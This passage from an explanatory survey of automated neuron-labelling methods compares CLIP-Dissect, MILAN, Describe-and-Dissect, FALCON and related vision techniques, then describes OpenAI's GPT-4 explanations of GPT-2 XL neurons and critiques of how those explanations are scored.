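The five layers have 3,904 neurons, so this is about 17 neurons a second. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 130 hours. The table understates the advantage over the older methods, because it leaves out the time people spent outlining objects for Broden. It also leaves out the training of CLIP, but OpenAI had already trained and released that model. A year earlier, a workshop version of *CLIP-Dissect* claimed only that it could label one layer of a large model in "tens of minutes".

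The speed doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, at least for output neurons. The 95% result is the most favourable because the concept set consisted of the 1,000 correct answers and the images came from ImageNet itself. With the same list but images from CIFAR-100, which has tiny pictures of other things, accuracy fell to 46%. A fairer comparison with Network Dissection used a scene classifier and gave both methods the same Broden images and concepts. Of the 267 output neurons whose class appears in Broden, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58.05% correctly and Network Dissection 43.82%, even though only Network Dissection could use the human annotations.

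CLIP-Dissect can sometimes name a concept that none of the images show, which makes it a partial exception to the rule that a pipeline can't find a horse neuron in a dataset with no horses. Using CIFAR-100 images, which include no dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. One heron neuron responded to pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, and CLIP evidently gave these higher similarity scores for "heron" than the other images. Network Dissection can't do this because a concept that appears in no image always has an IoU of zero.

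Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, so Oikarinen and Weng relied on human judgement. Two evaluators looked at the ten images that most strongly activated each of 500 randomly chosen neurons from two networks and said whether the label matched. The labels matched 65.5% of the time, counting "maybe" as half a match. The rate was highest in the first layer, at about 81%, and lowest in one middle layer, at 41%. In a larger study, paid raters gave the labels an average of 3.57 out of 5, less than one point above the 2.61 they gave to labels drawn at random. Both tests measure only how well a label fits a neuron's strongest responses. When Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from the top 1% and top 5% of activations, many were only loosely related to the label.

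The method also returns a word for every neuron, including those with no clear theme. A low similarity score can indicate that the word fits poorly. Oikarinen and Weng suggest ignoring labels with a SoftWPMI score of 0.16 or less, which would leave 78% of the neurons in ResNet-50 with a label. They chose that threshold using their own evaluators' ratings, so another network or word list would need a new cut-off.

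### When the right word is missing

Matching can only find the best concept on the list. Bykov and colleagues applied INVERT to a classifier trained on ImageNet. With the ordinary class names as concepts, INVERT labelled one neuron "African chameleon". They then added 50 images with a Chinese watermark and 50 with a Latin one, along with the two matching concepts. The label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUROC of 0.99. The neuron is one of the three that contribute most to the class "carton", so the network was partly recognising boxes by the writing on the photograph.

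It is hard to know how often a list lacks the best label for a neuron, but *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) provides an estimate. The method starts with ImageNet class names that suit the neuron and has a language model suggest better ones. An image generator draws each suggestion, and the method keeps the concept whose pictures activate the neuron most. For one neuron, the class names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the method chose "weightlifting". On average, a newly suggested label won for 25% of neurons. The starting list had 1,000 class names, and a list of 20,000 words would presumably leave fewer gaps. The 25% figure may also be too low, because the suggestions build on the starting list. A neuron for graduation clothes never got the right label because none of the class names led the language model to it. The search also takes a lot of computation, because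 it draws new pictures for each neuron and can't share work across neurons, as CLIP-Dissect does to run fast.

An easier remedy is to extend the list before matching. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) gave a vision-language model the images that most activated each neuron and added its suggestions to a list of ImageNet category names. They then generated pictures of each chosen label and measured how strongly these activated the neuron, as a share of its highest activation on real images. For CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50, the average rose from 31% to 36%, and to 39% when they also gave the vision-language model similar images that did not activate the neuron. The better candidates evidently outweighed the added risk of a wrong word matching by chance.

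Even with a suitable concept list, CLIP may not have learned enough about specialist images to score them accurately. The method uses CLIP only to produce scores, so researchers can replace it with another model. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) does this for breast X-rays, using a model trained on mammograms and their reports.

### When CLIP misjudges the image

CLIP learned from captions, which usually name objects rather than patterns. The caption of a zebra photo will include "zebra" but rarely "stripes". If CLIP gave the striped shirt in the earlier example a score of 0.18 for "stripes" instead of 0.29, the correlation for "stripes" would drop to 0.68, and the neuron would be labelled "zebra", which has a correlation of 0.75.

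Oikarinen and Weng found this mistake in the first layer of ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50, where CLIP-Dissect labelled a neuron "zebra" that probably detects stripes. It labelled another "underwater" that probably detects blue, though human annotators had made the same error. It also completely missed that a third neuron responds to white backgrounds. But it correctly labelled many other early neurons with colours or "stripes".

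Similar confusions occur in later layers when two things tend to appear together. Bouanani and colleagues describe a feature of a sparse autoencoder that responds to spider webs. Nearly all of its top images also contain a spider, so the existing methods chose "spider" or "garden spider". Their solution is to pair each top image with the most similar image, according to CLIP, that activates the neuron less than average. For webs, these were pictures of spiders and insects without a web. If a and b are CLIP's lists of numbers for the two images, each scaled to length 1, the method replaces a with

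a − γ(a·b)b

The product a·b measures how much the two images have in common, and the subtraction removes this shared part before the search for a label. With γ = 1, the subtraction removes all of it, and the method correctly finds "spider web". But this can remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the paired images showed other animals in the same surroundings, so the subtraction removed most of what makes an elephant an animal, and the label became "elephant tree", a plant. Setting γ to 0.5 brought back "African elephant".

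### When the label ignores where the neuron fired

CLIP-Dissect reduces both the neuron's map and the image to single numbers, so it loses information about which part of the picture the neuron responded to. In the earlier example, the neuron's top images all show planes against the sky. CLIP scores both "plane" and "sky" highly, but the map might show that the neuron fires only on the blue area around the plane. Oikarinen and Weng call this the method's main limitation compared with earlier work and link it to the method's trouble with simple patterns. INVERT, in its usual form, also averages the map.

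Network Dissection and the compositional methods do use the location, but their labels aren't better in every way. When Yan and colleagues ran Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect on the same ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's labels were generally more varied and tended to be more abstract. It also sometimes found concepts that Network Dissection had missed.

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) aims to keep information about where concepts appear in an image without relying on human outlines. The user lists any concepts in words, segmentation models draw the masks, and the search for a formula then proceeds much as in Mu and Andreas's method. The results are comparable to those of earlier methods on datasets with human annotations, and the method also works on datasets without them. However, the labels now depend on the segmentation model's mistakes instead of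 CLIP's, and the search still has to compare masks, which is the step that made the compositional method so slow.

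## Writing free-form descriptions of vision neurons

Some neurons respond to things that no single word names. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in a scene classifier that fires on patches of grass only when animals are nearby. The label "grass" would be too broad, and "animal" would be wrong. The formula "grass AND animal" is no better, because it matches only pixels that show both, and hardly any do. Formulas can also be clumsy where a simple phrase would do, as with "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" for vertical rails.

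A method that writes its own text could label these neurons "grass near animals" and "vertical rails". But it needs a way to turn a set of images into a phrase, and a way to choose between phrases without a fixed list of options.

### How MILAN chooses a phrase

Hernandez and colleagues' method, MILAN, takes the 15 images that most strongly activate a neuron, marks the regions where the activation is in the neuron's top 1%, and describes what these regions have in common. Existing caption datasets didn't suit this task because their captions described single, whole images, so Hernandez and colleagues paid people to write descriptions of sets of regions.

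Three people described each of about 20,000 neurons from seven networks: four image classifiers, two image generators and a vision transformer. Each person looked at the neuron's marked images and wrote one sentence about everything inside the marked regions. This produced about 60,000 descriptions, such as "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". Each description took roughly 30 seconds and cost roughly 8 cents, for a total of about 500 hours and $4,800.

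MILAN uses these descriptions to train two models. A captioning model estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person who saw the neuron's marked images E would write the description d. A language model trained on the text alone estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any neuron at all. The aim is to find the description with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI):

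PMI(d; E) = log p(d|E) − log p(d)

The first term alone would favour bland descriptions like "similar color patterns", which people write often because they fit so many neurons. The second term cancels this advantage. By Bayes' rule, PMI also equals log p(E|d) − log p(E). Since p(E) is the same for every description, the description with the highest PMI is the one that makes these particular images most likely. A bland phrase fits many other sets of images just as well, so it hardly makes this set more likely.

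Subtracting all of log p(d) penalises common words such as "the" too heavily, so the resulting text isn't fluent. MILAN therefore multiplies log p(d) by λ = 0.2. CLIP-Dissect later adapted this score, called WPMI, to choose words from a list.

Suppose that for one neuron, the captioning model gives "similar color patterns" a probability of 0.05 and "splashes of water" 0.04. For neurons in general, the two phrases have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, the bland phrase scores −3.00 + 0.78 = −2.22 and the specific one scores −3.22 + 1.84 = −1.38, so the method chooses the specific phrase.

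MILAN can't score every possible sentence, so it first searches for 50 descriptions to which the captioning model assigns high probability, then keeps the one with the highest WPMI. It can't choose a good description that the search misses.

### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on every network except one, then used BERTScore to compare its labels for that network with the human descriptions. BERTScore compares texts by meaning as well as by exact wording. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on the four classifiers, while Network Dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25 and logical formulas scored 0.01 to 0.03. Dropping the second term of the objective lowered MILAN's score on all four classifiers by 0.01 to 0.08.

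These figures are hard to interpret because people hardly agreed with each other. On the same four networks, the average agreement between different people's descriptions of the same neuron was only 0.17 to 0.27, lower than MILAN's agreement with them. A label could score well just by resembling what people typically write.

Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, concluded that the human descriptions used to train MILAN are too noisy to serve as a standard for comparing methods. They compared their own method with MILAN and CLIP-Dissect on 103 neurons for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. They also tested giving every neuron the label "depictions". On average, this useless label matched the human descriptions better than any of the three methods did, on all three measures of similarity. The noise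 may also have made MILAN's own labels vaguer.

MILAN's labels are shorter and less varied than human ones. They average 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for people, and use about 1,000 different words instead of 4,600. Some are very precise, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Others fail badly. MILAN labelled a neuron for sea life "similar color patterns" and another neuron "noodle dishes", even though its images included brass instruments. For a third neuron, the marked regions showed a crowd, but MILAN described the athletes elsewhere in the images.

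*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer et al., 2024) tested labels without human descriptions. It used an image generator to make pictures from each label, then checked whether the neuron responded more to these pictures than to ordinary photographs. Across six networks, MILAN's average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, while CLIP-Dissect's was between 0.78 and 0.95. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because an image generator can't make useful test images from labels like "white areas" or "nothing". Even so, the result suggests that free-form text can be less accurate than a word from a list.

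### How Describe-and-Dissect works

By the time Bai and colleagues developed their method, Describe-and-Dissect, they could use ready-made models to caption images, summarise text and draw pictures. The method therefore needs no new training and no human descriptions of neurons. It works as follows:

1. It cuts out the regions of the top images where the neuron fires most strongly. It adds these crops to the original images and ranks them all by the neuron's mean activation.
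2. BLIP, a captioning model, writes a caption for each of the highest-ranked images and crops.
3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, shortens the captions and summarises what most of them have in common. This gives five candidate labels of one to five words each.
4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, draws ten pictures of each candidate.
5. The subject model processes all 50 pictures, and the method chooses the candidate with the best score.

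The crops show where the neuron fired, information that CLIP-Dissect does not use. Whole images are sometimes needed too. For one early neuron, the crops showed only the colour blue, while the whole images suggested water.

Summarising the captions reveals themes that no single caption would. The instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo include an example with captions about a girl in a red tractor, a toy car on a red ottoman and a red dress with silver studs, for which the right answer is "red-themed scenes". When Bai and colleagues left out the summary and used the captions as candidates, a neuron that responds to the colour orange got the label "pile of oranges", which described just one of its images.

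The generated pictures help to rule out things that merely happen to appear in the top images. To score a candidate, the method ranks all 50 pictures by how strongly they activate the neuron, then averages the squares of the candidate's five best ranks. If these are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, the average is 15. If another candidate's are 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, its average is 62. The method then places the five candidates in order, starting with the lowest average, and calculates

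score = (5 − place) × similarity

where similarity is CLIP's measure of how much the candidate's pictures resemble the neuron's original top images. The first-placed candidate's similarity is multiplied by 4 and the second's by 3, so the second can overtake the first only if its pictures are at least a third more similar to the originals. Zaigrajew and colleagues later turned this single round of proposing and testing into a loop.

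Human raters found the labels only slightly better after the last two steps. For 200 neurons, the average rating rose from 3.84 out of 5 for the first candidate to 3.97 for the chosen one, with no change in the first layer. But a rater who sees only the top images can't tell when a label describes something incidental in them, so this comparison could easily miss the main benefit of the generated pictures.

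### The human evaluation

Bai and colleagues compared their labels with those of three other methods. They drew 800 hidden neurons at random from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 200 from a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. Three paid workers judged each neuron, making 3,000 judgements in all. Each worker saw ten images that strongly activated the neuron and four labels, one from each method, then rated every label from 1 to 5 and picked the best.

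| Method | Picked as best, ResNet-50 | Picked as best, ResNet-18 | Average rating, ResNet-50 | Average rating, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 50.89% | 54.67% | 4.15 | 4.14 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 23.11% | 19.39% | 3.67 | 3.52 |
| MILAN | 13.29% | 13.32% | 3.21 | 3.14 |
| Network Dissection | 12.71% | 12.62% | 3.14 | 3.33 |

Workers picked Describe-and-Dissect more than twice as often as the next best method on both networks. These results exclude about a quarter of the judgements, in which the worker's favourite label wasn't among those that worker had rated highest. That left 1,744 of 2,400 judgements for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18.

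The choice of images may have put MILAN at a disadvantage. Workers saw the images with the highest mean activation, but Bai and colleagues think MILAN would have done better with images ranked by maximum activation. The workers also saw no marks showing where the neuron fired. Like the human ratings of CLIP-Dissect's labels, the study tests only how well a label fits the neuron's strongest responses. This favours Describe-and-Dissect, which writes its labels by summarising the top images.

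Turning images into captions also loses information. Captions seldom mention contrast or the position of things, so the summary can't recover those details. For one neuron that seems to respond to animal ears, the label left out the ears and added that the animals were resting. When a neuron has no clear theme, the method tends to produce a generic label like "patterned items".

### Words from web captions and phrases from GPT-3

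Two other methods from 2023 give richer labels than a single word without writing a description from scratch. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj et al., 2023) introduced FALCON, which crops a neuron's top-activating images to the regions that contribute most to its activation. For each crop, it uses CLIP to find the five best-matching captions among 400 million from the web, then breaks them into words and short phrases. A word's score for one image is the highest CLIP similarity among the captions that contain it, or zero if none do, and its overall score is the average across the images.

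FALCON then looks for images that activate the layer's other neurons much as the top images do but barely activate this one, and discards any word that also describes them. One neuron responds to the komondor, a dog with a white, corded coat. Its highest-scoring words were "white" and "dog", but FALCON removed both because they also described the images that barely activated it, leaving "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". This makes the label more specific, but Bouanani and colleagues object that deleting a partly relevant word may make the label less accurate.

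FALCON also leaves most neurons without a label, because it requires more than ten strongly activating images, and only about 20% of the neurons in the final layers that Kalibhat and colleagues studied had that many. In a user study of 115 features, people preferred FALCON's words 86% of the time and MILAN's description 13% of the time. However, they were asked which label fitted the strongly activating images and not the weakly activating ones, and FALCON had used those same weakly activating images to choose its words. Kopf and colleagues found that FALCON's labels did about as well as chance, but they had to switch off its filters to get enough neurons for a comparison, so their test included neurons that FALCON would normally have rejected.

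Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, still chose descriptions from a fixed list, but had GPT-3 write the list. They asked it for short phrases describing the visual features that distinguish each class the network can recognise. They found the important part of each top image by covering small areas in turn and measuring how much the neuron's activation changed. CLIP then picked the phrase that best matched those parts on average.

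The labels can read like free-form text, such as "a clock face with numbers or markings" and "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado". When Zhao and colleagues disabled the avocado neuron, the network's accuracy on the class "guacamole" fell by 84%, which supports the label. However, they compared their labels with human descriptions only in selected examples. A list built from class names will also tend to miss anything the network isn't supposed to use, such as a watermark.

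### Giving the images to one model

Describe-and-Dissect uses BLIP to caption the images and GPT-3.5 Turbo to find their common theme. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text together, can do both tasks. Bai and colleagues tried replacing both models with GPT-4o, and the labels were often similar. The original pair did better on neurons for which BLIP wrote better captions than GPT-4o.

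A vision-language model can compare images more directly when it is given them all at once. To get better candidate labels, Bouanani and colleagues showed the model a neuron's top images in one grid and contrasting images in another, and asked what was present only in the first grid.

Showing the model where the neuron fired is harder. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, used GPT-4o to describe neurons inside LLaVA, an open vision-language model with 352,256 MLP neurons. Because GPT-4o and LLaVA divide images differently, the researchers couldn't list the activation of each image patch, as OpenAI had done with text tokens. They tried representing the patches as numbered codes, but GPT-4o couldn't learn what the codes meant from a few examples. They succeeded by altering the picture itself, making each patch more transparent the more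 strongly it activated the neuron.

GPT-4o was poor at locating objects in an image, so Xu and colleagues used a segmentation model to score the labels. The model outlined whatever the label named, and they measured the correlation between the outline and the real activations. This is similar to Network Dissection, except that the label comes first and no human has to draw the outline.

Some researchers still start with captions. To label features of sparse autoencoders, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives a language model captions of image patches, each with an activation from 0 to 10. The activations indicate which captions matter most, information that the language model in Describe-and-Dissect doesn't get. But the captions contain a lot of padding that the model has to ignore, such as a remark that a patch of sky looks "serene and peaceful".

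### The cost in speed

Describe-and-Dissect takes about 38.8 seconds per neuron on a Tesla V100 GPU. The per-neuron times below for CLIP-Dissect and MILAN are the total times from Oikarinen and Weng's test on an older GPU, divided by the 3,904 neurons they labelled. A dash marks a method without a comparable timing.

| Method | Human annotation | Training | Time per neuron | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
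| CLIP-Dissect | None | None | 0.06 seconds | Word or phrase from a list |
| MILAN | 60,000 descriptions, collected once | A captioning model and a language model | 0.9 seconds | Generated phrase |
| FALCON | None | None | – | Set of words from web captions |
| Zhao and colleagues | None | None | – | Phrase from a list written by GPT-3 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | None | None | 38.8 seconds | Generated phrase, chosen by testing |

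At this rate, Describe-and-Dissect would take 42 hours to label the five layers of ResNet-50 that CLIP-Dissect labels in about 4 minutes. That is about 650 times as long, and the gap would probably be larger on the same GPU. Describe-and-Dissect can't reuse computation across neurons as CLIP-Dissect does, because it has to write new summaries and generate 50 new images for each neuron.

Bai and colleagues didn't optimise their method for speed, and they note that users can skip the generated pictures to save time. The ratings suggest that this would make the labels only slightly worse, at least as summaries of the top images. Even with the pictures, the method would take about a third of the 130 hours a person would need.

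A researcher could also combine the methods by labelling the whole network with CLIP-Dissect in a few minutes, then using Describe-and-Dissect on the most interesting neurons, at about 90 an hour. The weakness is that the researcher would choose those neurons based on their CLIP-Dissect labels. If CLIP-Dissect labels the neuron for grass near animals just "grass", the researcher may never look at it again.

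## Using one language model to explain another's neurons

Labelling a vision neuron requires a way to turn images into words, such as a captioning model or a model like CLIP. In a language model the evidence is already text, so another language model can read it directly. In May 2023, Steven Bills and nine colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL and to score every label. Most scores were low, and the neurons, the labels and the scoring could each be a cause. Other researchers soon found serious errors even in the labels that scored well.

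### Writing the description

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen et al., 2023), OpenAI started with 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data. For each neuron, its pipeline picked the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token.

It then turned the activations into whole numbers from 0 to 10. Negative activations became 0 and the neuron's highest activation became 10, so if the highest was 4.0, an activation of 2.0 became 5. Dropping the negative values loses little in GPT-2 XL, whose neurons' activations barely go below zero. In newer models, where activations can be strongly negative, dropping them would hide the inputs that produce those negative values.

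GPT-4 received each excerpt as a list, with one token and its activation on each line. Many neurons are inactive on most tokens, so their lists were nearly all zeros. For neurons active on fewer than 20% of tokens, the prompt picked out the tokens with non-zero activations, as Zhang and Wang describe in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). The prompt also contained a few examples of other neurons with their descriptions, and GPT-4 followed the pattern by writing a short phrase to describe the new neuron. Its description of the 131st neuron in the fifth layer was about citations. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows this neuron's real and predicted activations on a reference to the Testament of Moses, and they support the label.

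### Predicting activations from the description

OpenAI used GPT-4 as the simulator too. Given the label and a new excerpt, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on every token as a number from 0 to 10.

OpenAI found a way to get GPT-4's predictions of a neuron's activations for a whole excerpt from one prompt, where asking about one token at a time would take 64. The prompt lists all the tokens of the excerpt, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation. At every position in a text, a language model calculates a probability for each token that might come next, so the program can ignore "unknown" and look up the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the numbers 0 to 10 at that position. In the prompt's worked examples, the activations start out as "unknown" and switch to real numbers partway through, so numbers are always a plausible continuation.

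The program then combines these probabilities into an expected value. If p(k) is the probability of the number k, the simulated activation is

s = Σ k·p(k) / Σ p(k)

where both sums run from 0 to 10. Dividing by the second sum corrects for any probability that went to tokens other than these numbers.

For the imagined neuron for units of weight or volume, a new excerpt might contain the words "about two pounds or kilos". At "pounds", GPT-4 might give 8 a probability of 0.2, 9 a probability of 0.4 and 10 a probability of 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 going to other tokens. The expected value is then (1.6 + 3.6 + 2.0) / 0.8 = 9. At "two", it might give 0 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4, so the expected value is 2. Using the most likely number at "two" would give 0 and ignore the 0.4 probability of 5.

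This shortcut works only if the simulator's probabilities are available. OpenAI soon stopped providing them for GPT-4, so Lee and colleagues had to use a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, as their simulator. Simulation takes a lot of computing even with the shortcut, and Paulo and colleagues later replaced it with tests that need less.

### Turning the predictions into a score

The simulation score is the correlation between the real and simulated activations, calculated as in the earlier example with stripes and zebras. For the five tokens in "about two pounds or kilos", the numbers might be:

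| Token | Real activation | Simulated activation |
|---|---|---|
| about | 0 | 0 |
| two | 0 | 2 |
| pounds | 8 | 9 |
| or | 0 | 0 |
| kilos | 6 | 5 |

The averages are 2.8 and 3.2. Once they are subtracted, the products add up to 57.2 and the two sums of squares are 60.8 and 58.8. The score is therefore 57.2 / √(60.8 × 58.8), or about 0.96.

The difference between the simulator's scale of 0 to 10 and the neuron's own scale doesn't affect the correlation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance in the real activations that the predictions capture, which is about 92% here. Predictions need a correlation of about 0.71 to capture half the variance.

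A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the remaining errors are harmless to the subject model. OpenAI therefore also tried ablation scoring, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model runs. Zhang and Wang and Atkinson and Feucht both give the formula:

ablation score = 1 − E[D(simulated, real)] / E[D(average, real)]

D measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ between two runs, and E is the average over many texts. In the "simulated" run the neuron takes the simulator's values, and in the "average" run it stays fixed at its mean activation. A score of 1 means the subject model's output is the same as with the real activations, and 0 means the label is no more useful than knowing the neuron's mean activation. Calculating this score for every neuron would have taken too much compute, but OpenAI found that correlation was a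 reasonable substitute.

When GPT-4 is both the explainer and the simulator, the explainer might word a label in a way that helps the simulator but means nothing to a person. OpenAI checked for this by asking people to compare explanations, and people preferred the ones with higher scores. This check can't rule out subtler problems, such as both models misunderstanding a concept in the same way. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) points out that a wrong label can then still score well, and recommends using two different models.

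### Top excerpts and random excerpts

The score also depends on which excerpts the simulator predicts activations for. OpenAI's random-only scoring uses five excerpts drawn at random, and its top-and-random scoring adds five that activate the neuron strongly.

Random excerpts represent ordinary text more fairly, but they often contain no activations to predict. Five excerpts total only 320 tokens. If a neuron fires on one token in 1,000, and those tokens are scattered randomly through the text, there is a 73% chance that it won't fire on any of the 320. All the real activations would then be zero, and the correlation would be undefined.

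Adding top excerpts solves this problem but makes the test easier. Half the text now comes from the neuron's strongest responses, which the label was written to describe. A neuron that fires strongly on baseball and weakly on a dozen other things could get a good top-and-random score with the label "baseball". OpenAI accepted this partly because it wanted to know how well the method would work if the problem of polysemantic neurons were solved.

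### The results for GPT-2 XL

OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, the label captured more than half the variance. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, give a mean score of about 0.15. A label with that score would capture about 2% of the variance.

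Scores were lower in later layers, and most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons were in early ones. Scores also fell steeply as OpenAI moved to larger subject models, which was a problem because the method was meant for the largest models. Larger models may score worse because they have more of the later layers that are hard to explain.

OpenAI considered most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting". To find better ones, the researchers looked for neurons whose behaviour they couldn't predict from a table of average activations for each token, because such neurons must depend on context. Pichat and colleagues list several of the neurons that OpenAI described:

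- One fires on "had", but only in hypothetical statements about how things could have been different.
- Another fires on "together" when it comes after "get".
- A third fires when something breaks a pattern, as in the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5.
- A fourth fires when the next word is likely to be "from", whatever the current word is.

OpenAI tried several ways to raise the scores. Stronger explainer models raised them, but only slowly. Training the subject model with a different activation function also raised them, but this doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing model.

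Revising the labels also raised the scores. GPT-4 suggested texts that might contradict its label, the pipeline ran them through the subject model, and GPT-4 then rewrote the label to fit the new activations. For example, if the label was "units of measurement in recipes", GPT-4 might suggest a sentence from a medicine leaflet. If the neuron fires on "milligram" in that sentence, the revised label should no longer mention recipes.

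### Three reasons for a low score

A low score can mean that the explainer missed a good description, that the simulator misapplied one, or that no short description fits the neuron. Each cause calls for a different response, and researchers can't tell which applies from the score alone. They can separate the causes by changing one part of the pipeline and holding the rest fixed.

| Cause | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
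|---|---|---|
| Poor explainer | A good short label exists, but the explainer doesn't find it | Have a stronger model or a person write the label |
| Weak simulator | The label is right, but the predictions made from it are wrong | Have a stronger model or a person predict activations from the same label |
| No short description | No phrase predicts the activations well | Check whether the score stays low after both changes |

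The explainer, GPT-4, was clearly responsible for some of the low scores, since explanations written by OpenAI's contractors scored higher. But the human explanations also scored low in absolute terms, as Pichat and colleagues note, so replacing GPT-4 with a person would still leave scores low.

Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and numbers in the explainer's prompt with the plain text, followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. For randomly chosen neurons, this raised the average score of GPT-3.5's explanations from 0.096 to 0.125, while GPT-4's average hardly changed, from 0.121 to 0.124. The more readable prompt evidently helped the weaker model catch up.

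OpenAI also tested explainers on "neuron puzzles", which are invented activation patterns with a known right answer. Researchers can compare the explanation with that answer directly, so they don't need a simulator. The puzzles isolate the explainer better than anything else in the project, but there are only 19, and Lee and colleagues found that the differences between their prompts were barely significant.

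The simulator was a limitation too. OpenAI found that larger models made better simulators, but even the best was worse than a person. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker simulator can make decent labels look poor. They took neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data and had GPT-4 label them again using the original prompt format. With GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator, the new labels scored 0.23 on average. But five of the researchers rated labels for neurons of this kind without knowing which prompt had produced them, and gave those from the original format an average of 4.4 out of 5.

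Part of the fall to 0.23 has other explanations. Some of the neurons had probably scored above 0.35 by luck, and OpenAI's published labels had gone through extra refinement. The ratings may also be too generous, as with the human ratings of vision labels.

An OpenAI experiment suggests that the low scores are partly due to the neurons themselves. OpenAI searched for directions, which are weighted mixtures of the neurons in a layer, that are easier to explain. It started with a random direction and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. It then adjusted the weights to bring the real activations closer to the simulated ones, generated a new explanation for the adjusted direction, and repeated the process. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, according to Atkinson and Feucht, while the layer's neurons averaged 0.147.

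The explainer and simulator could therefore score well on something in that layer. This doesn't prove that the neurons have no short descriptions, because the search selected for directions that GPT-4 could explain and simulate, and so against any concept that GPT-4 handles badly, even one that a neuron tracks perfectly. OpenAI suggested that some neurons might represent a single concept that people have no word for. Such a neuron would look polysemantic to any explainer, human or not. Researchers returned to GPT-2 XL in 2026 as part of the debate about polysemantic neurons.

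### Errors in the labels that scored best

Huang and colleagues tested whether a high score reliably indicates a good label. They randomly sampled 300 of the neurons that scored 0.8 or more and treated each label as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the label covers and nothing else.

They tested each half of the claim separately. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To find omissions, they searched a large body of text for phrases that did make the neuron fire and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the invalid or ambiguous ones.

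On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases their labels covered (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the phrases that made the neurons fire (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not on "2003". A neuron labelled "reflexive pronouns" fired on "themselves" but not on "herself", and also fired in a sentence about twisting a doorknob.

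The labels carried some information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 score of 0.00. The test was harsh in counting any activation above zero as firing. OpenAI had based the labels on the strongest activations, so some of the omissions are probably weak responses. The low threshold doesn't explain the false alarms, though, because a neuron that detects days of the week should activate above zero on "Thursday".

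Huang and colleagues use a simple case to show how such a label can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but the score falls only if the test excerpts mention 2001. If a share n of all excerpts do, the chance that at least one of five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains a false alarm, the chance of one appearing in the test text is about 0.5%, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score. When a false alarm does appear, it can lower the score a lot. In the earlier example, a simulated activation of 9 instead of 2 for the word "two" would have cut the score from 0.96 to 0.54.

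The score is therefore biased towards labels that are too broad, because the test rarely includes the extra cases they cover. OpenAI's researchers noticed this with a neuron that fires on "don't stop" and "can't stop". As Zhang and Wang explain, the label "stop" scores well because the neuron's top excerpts all contain the word and few random excerpts do. The problem is worse for neurons with rarer and more specific triggers.

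Across the 300 neurons, the correlation between simulation score and F1 score was only −0.1. This suggests that a label scoring 0.95 in simulation is no more likely to be accurate than one scoring 0.85. All 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, so the result doesn't show that the score is useless over its full range.

### Swapping activations to test the effect

Huang and colleagues also tested whether neurons labelled with a concept pass information about that concept through the model. OpenAI had not claimed that they do, but editing a model by changing the neurons for a concept depends on it.

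The test copies neuron activations from one input to another. Suppose the subject model completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher records the activations of the neurons under test on the first prompt, then uses them to replace the same neurons' activations while the model processes the second. If these neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, they don't carry it, at least for this task.

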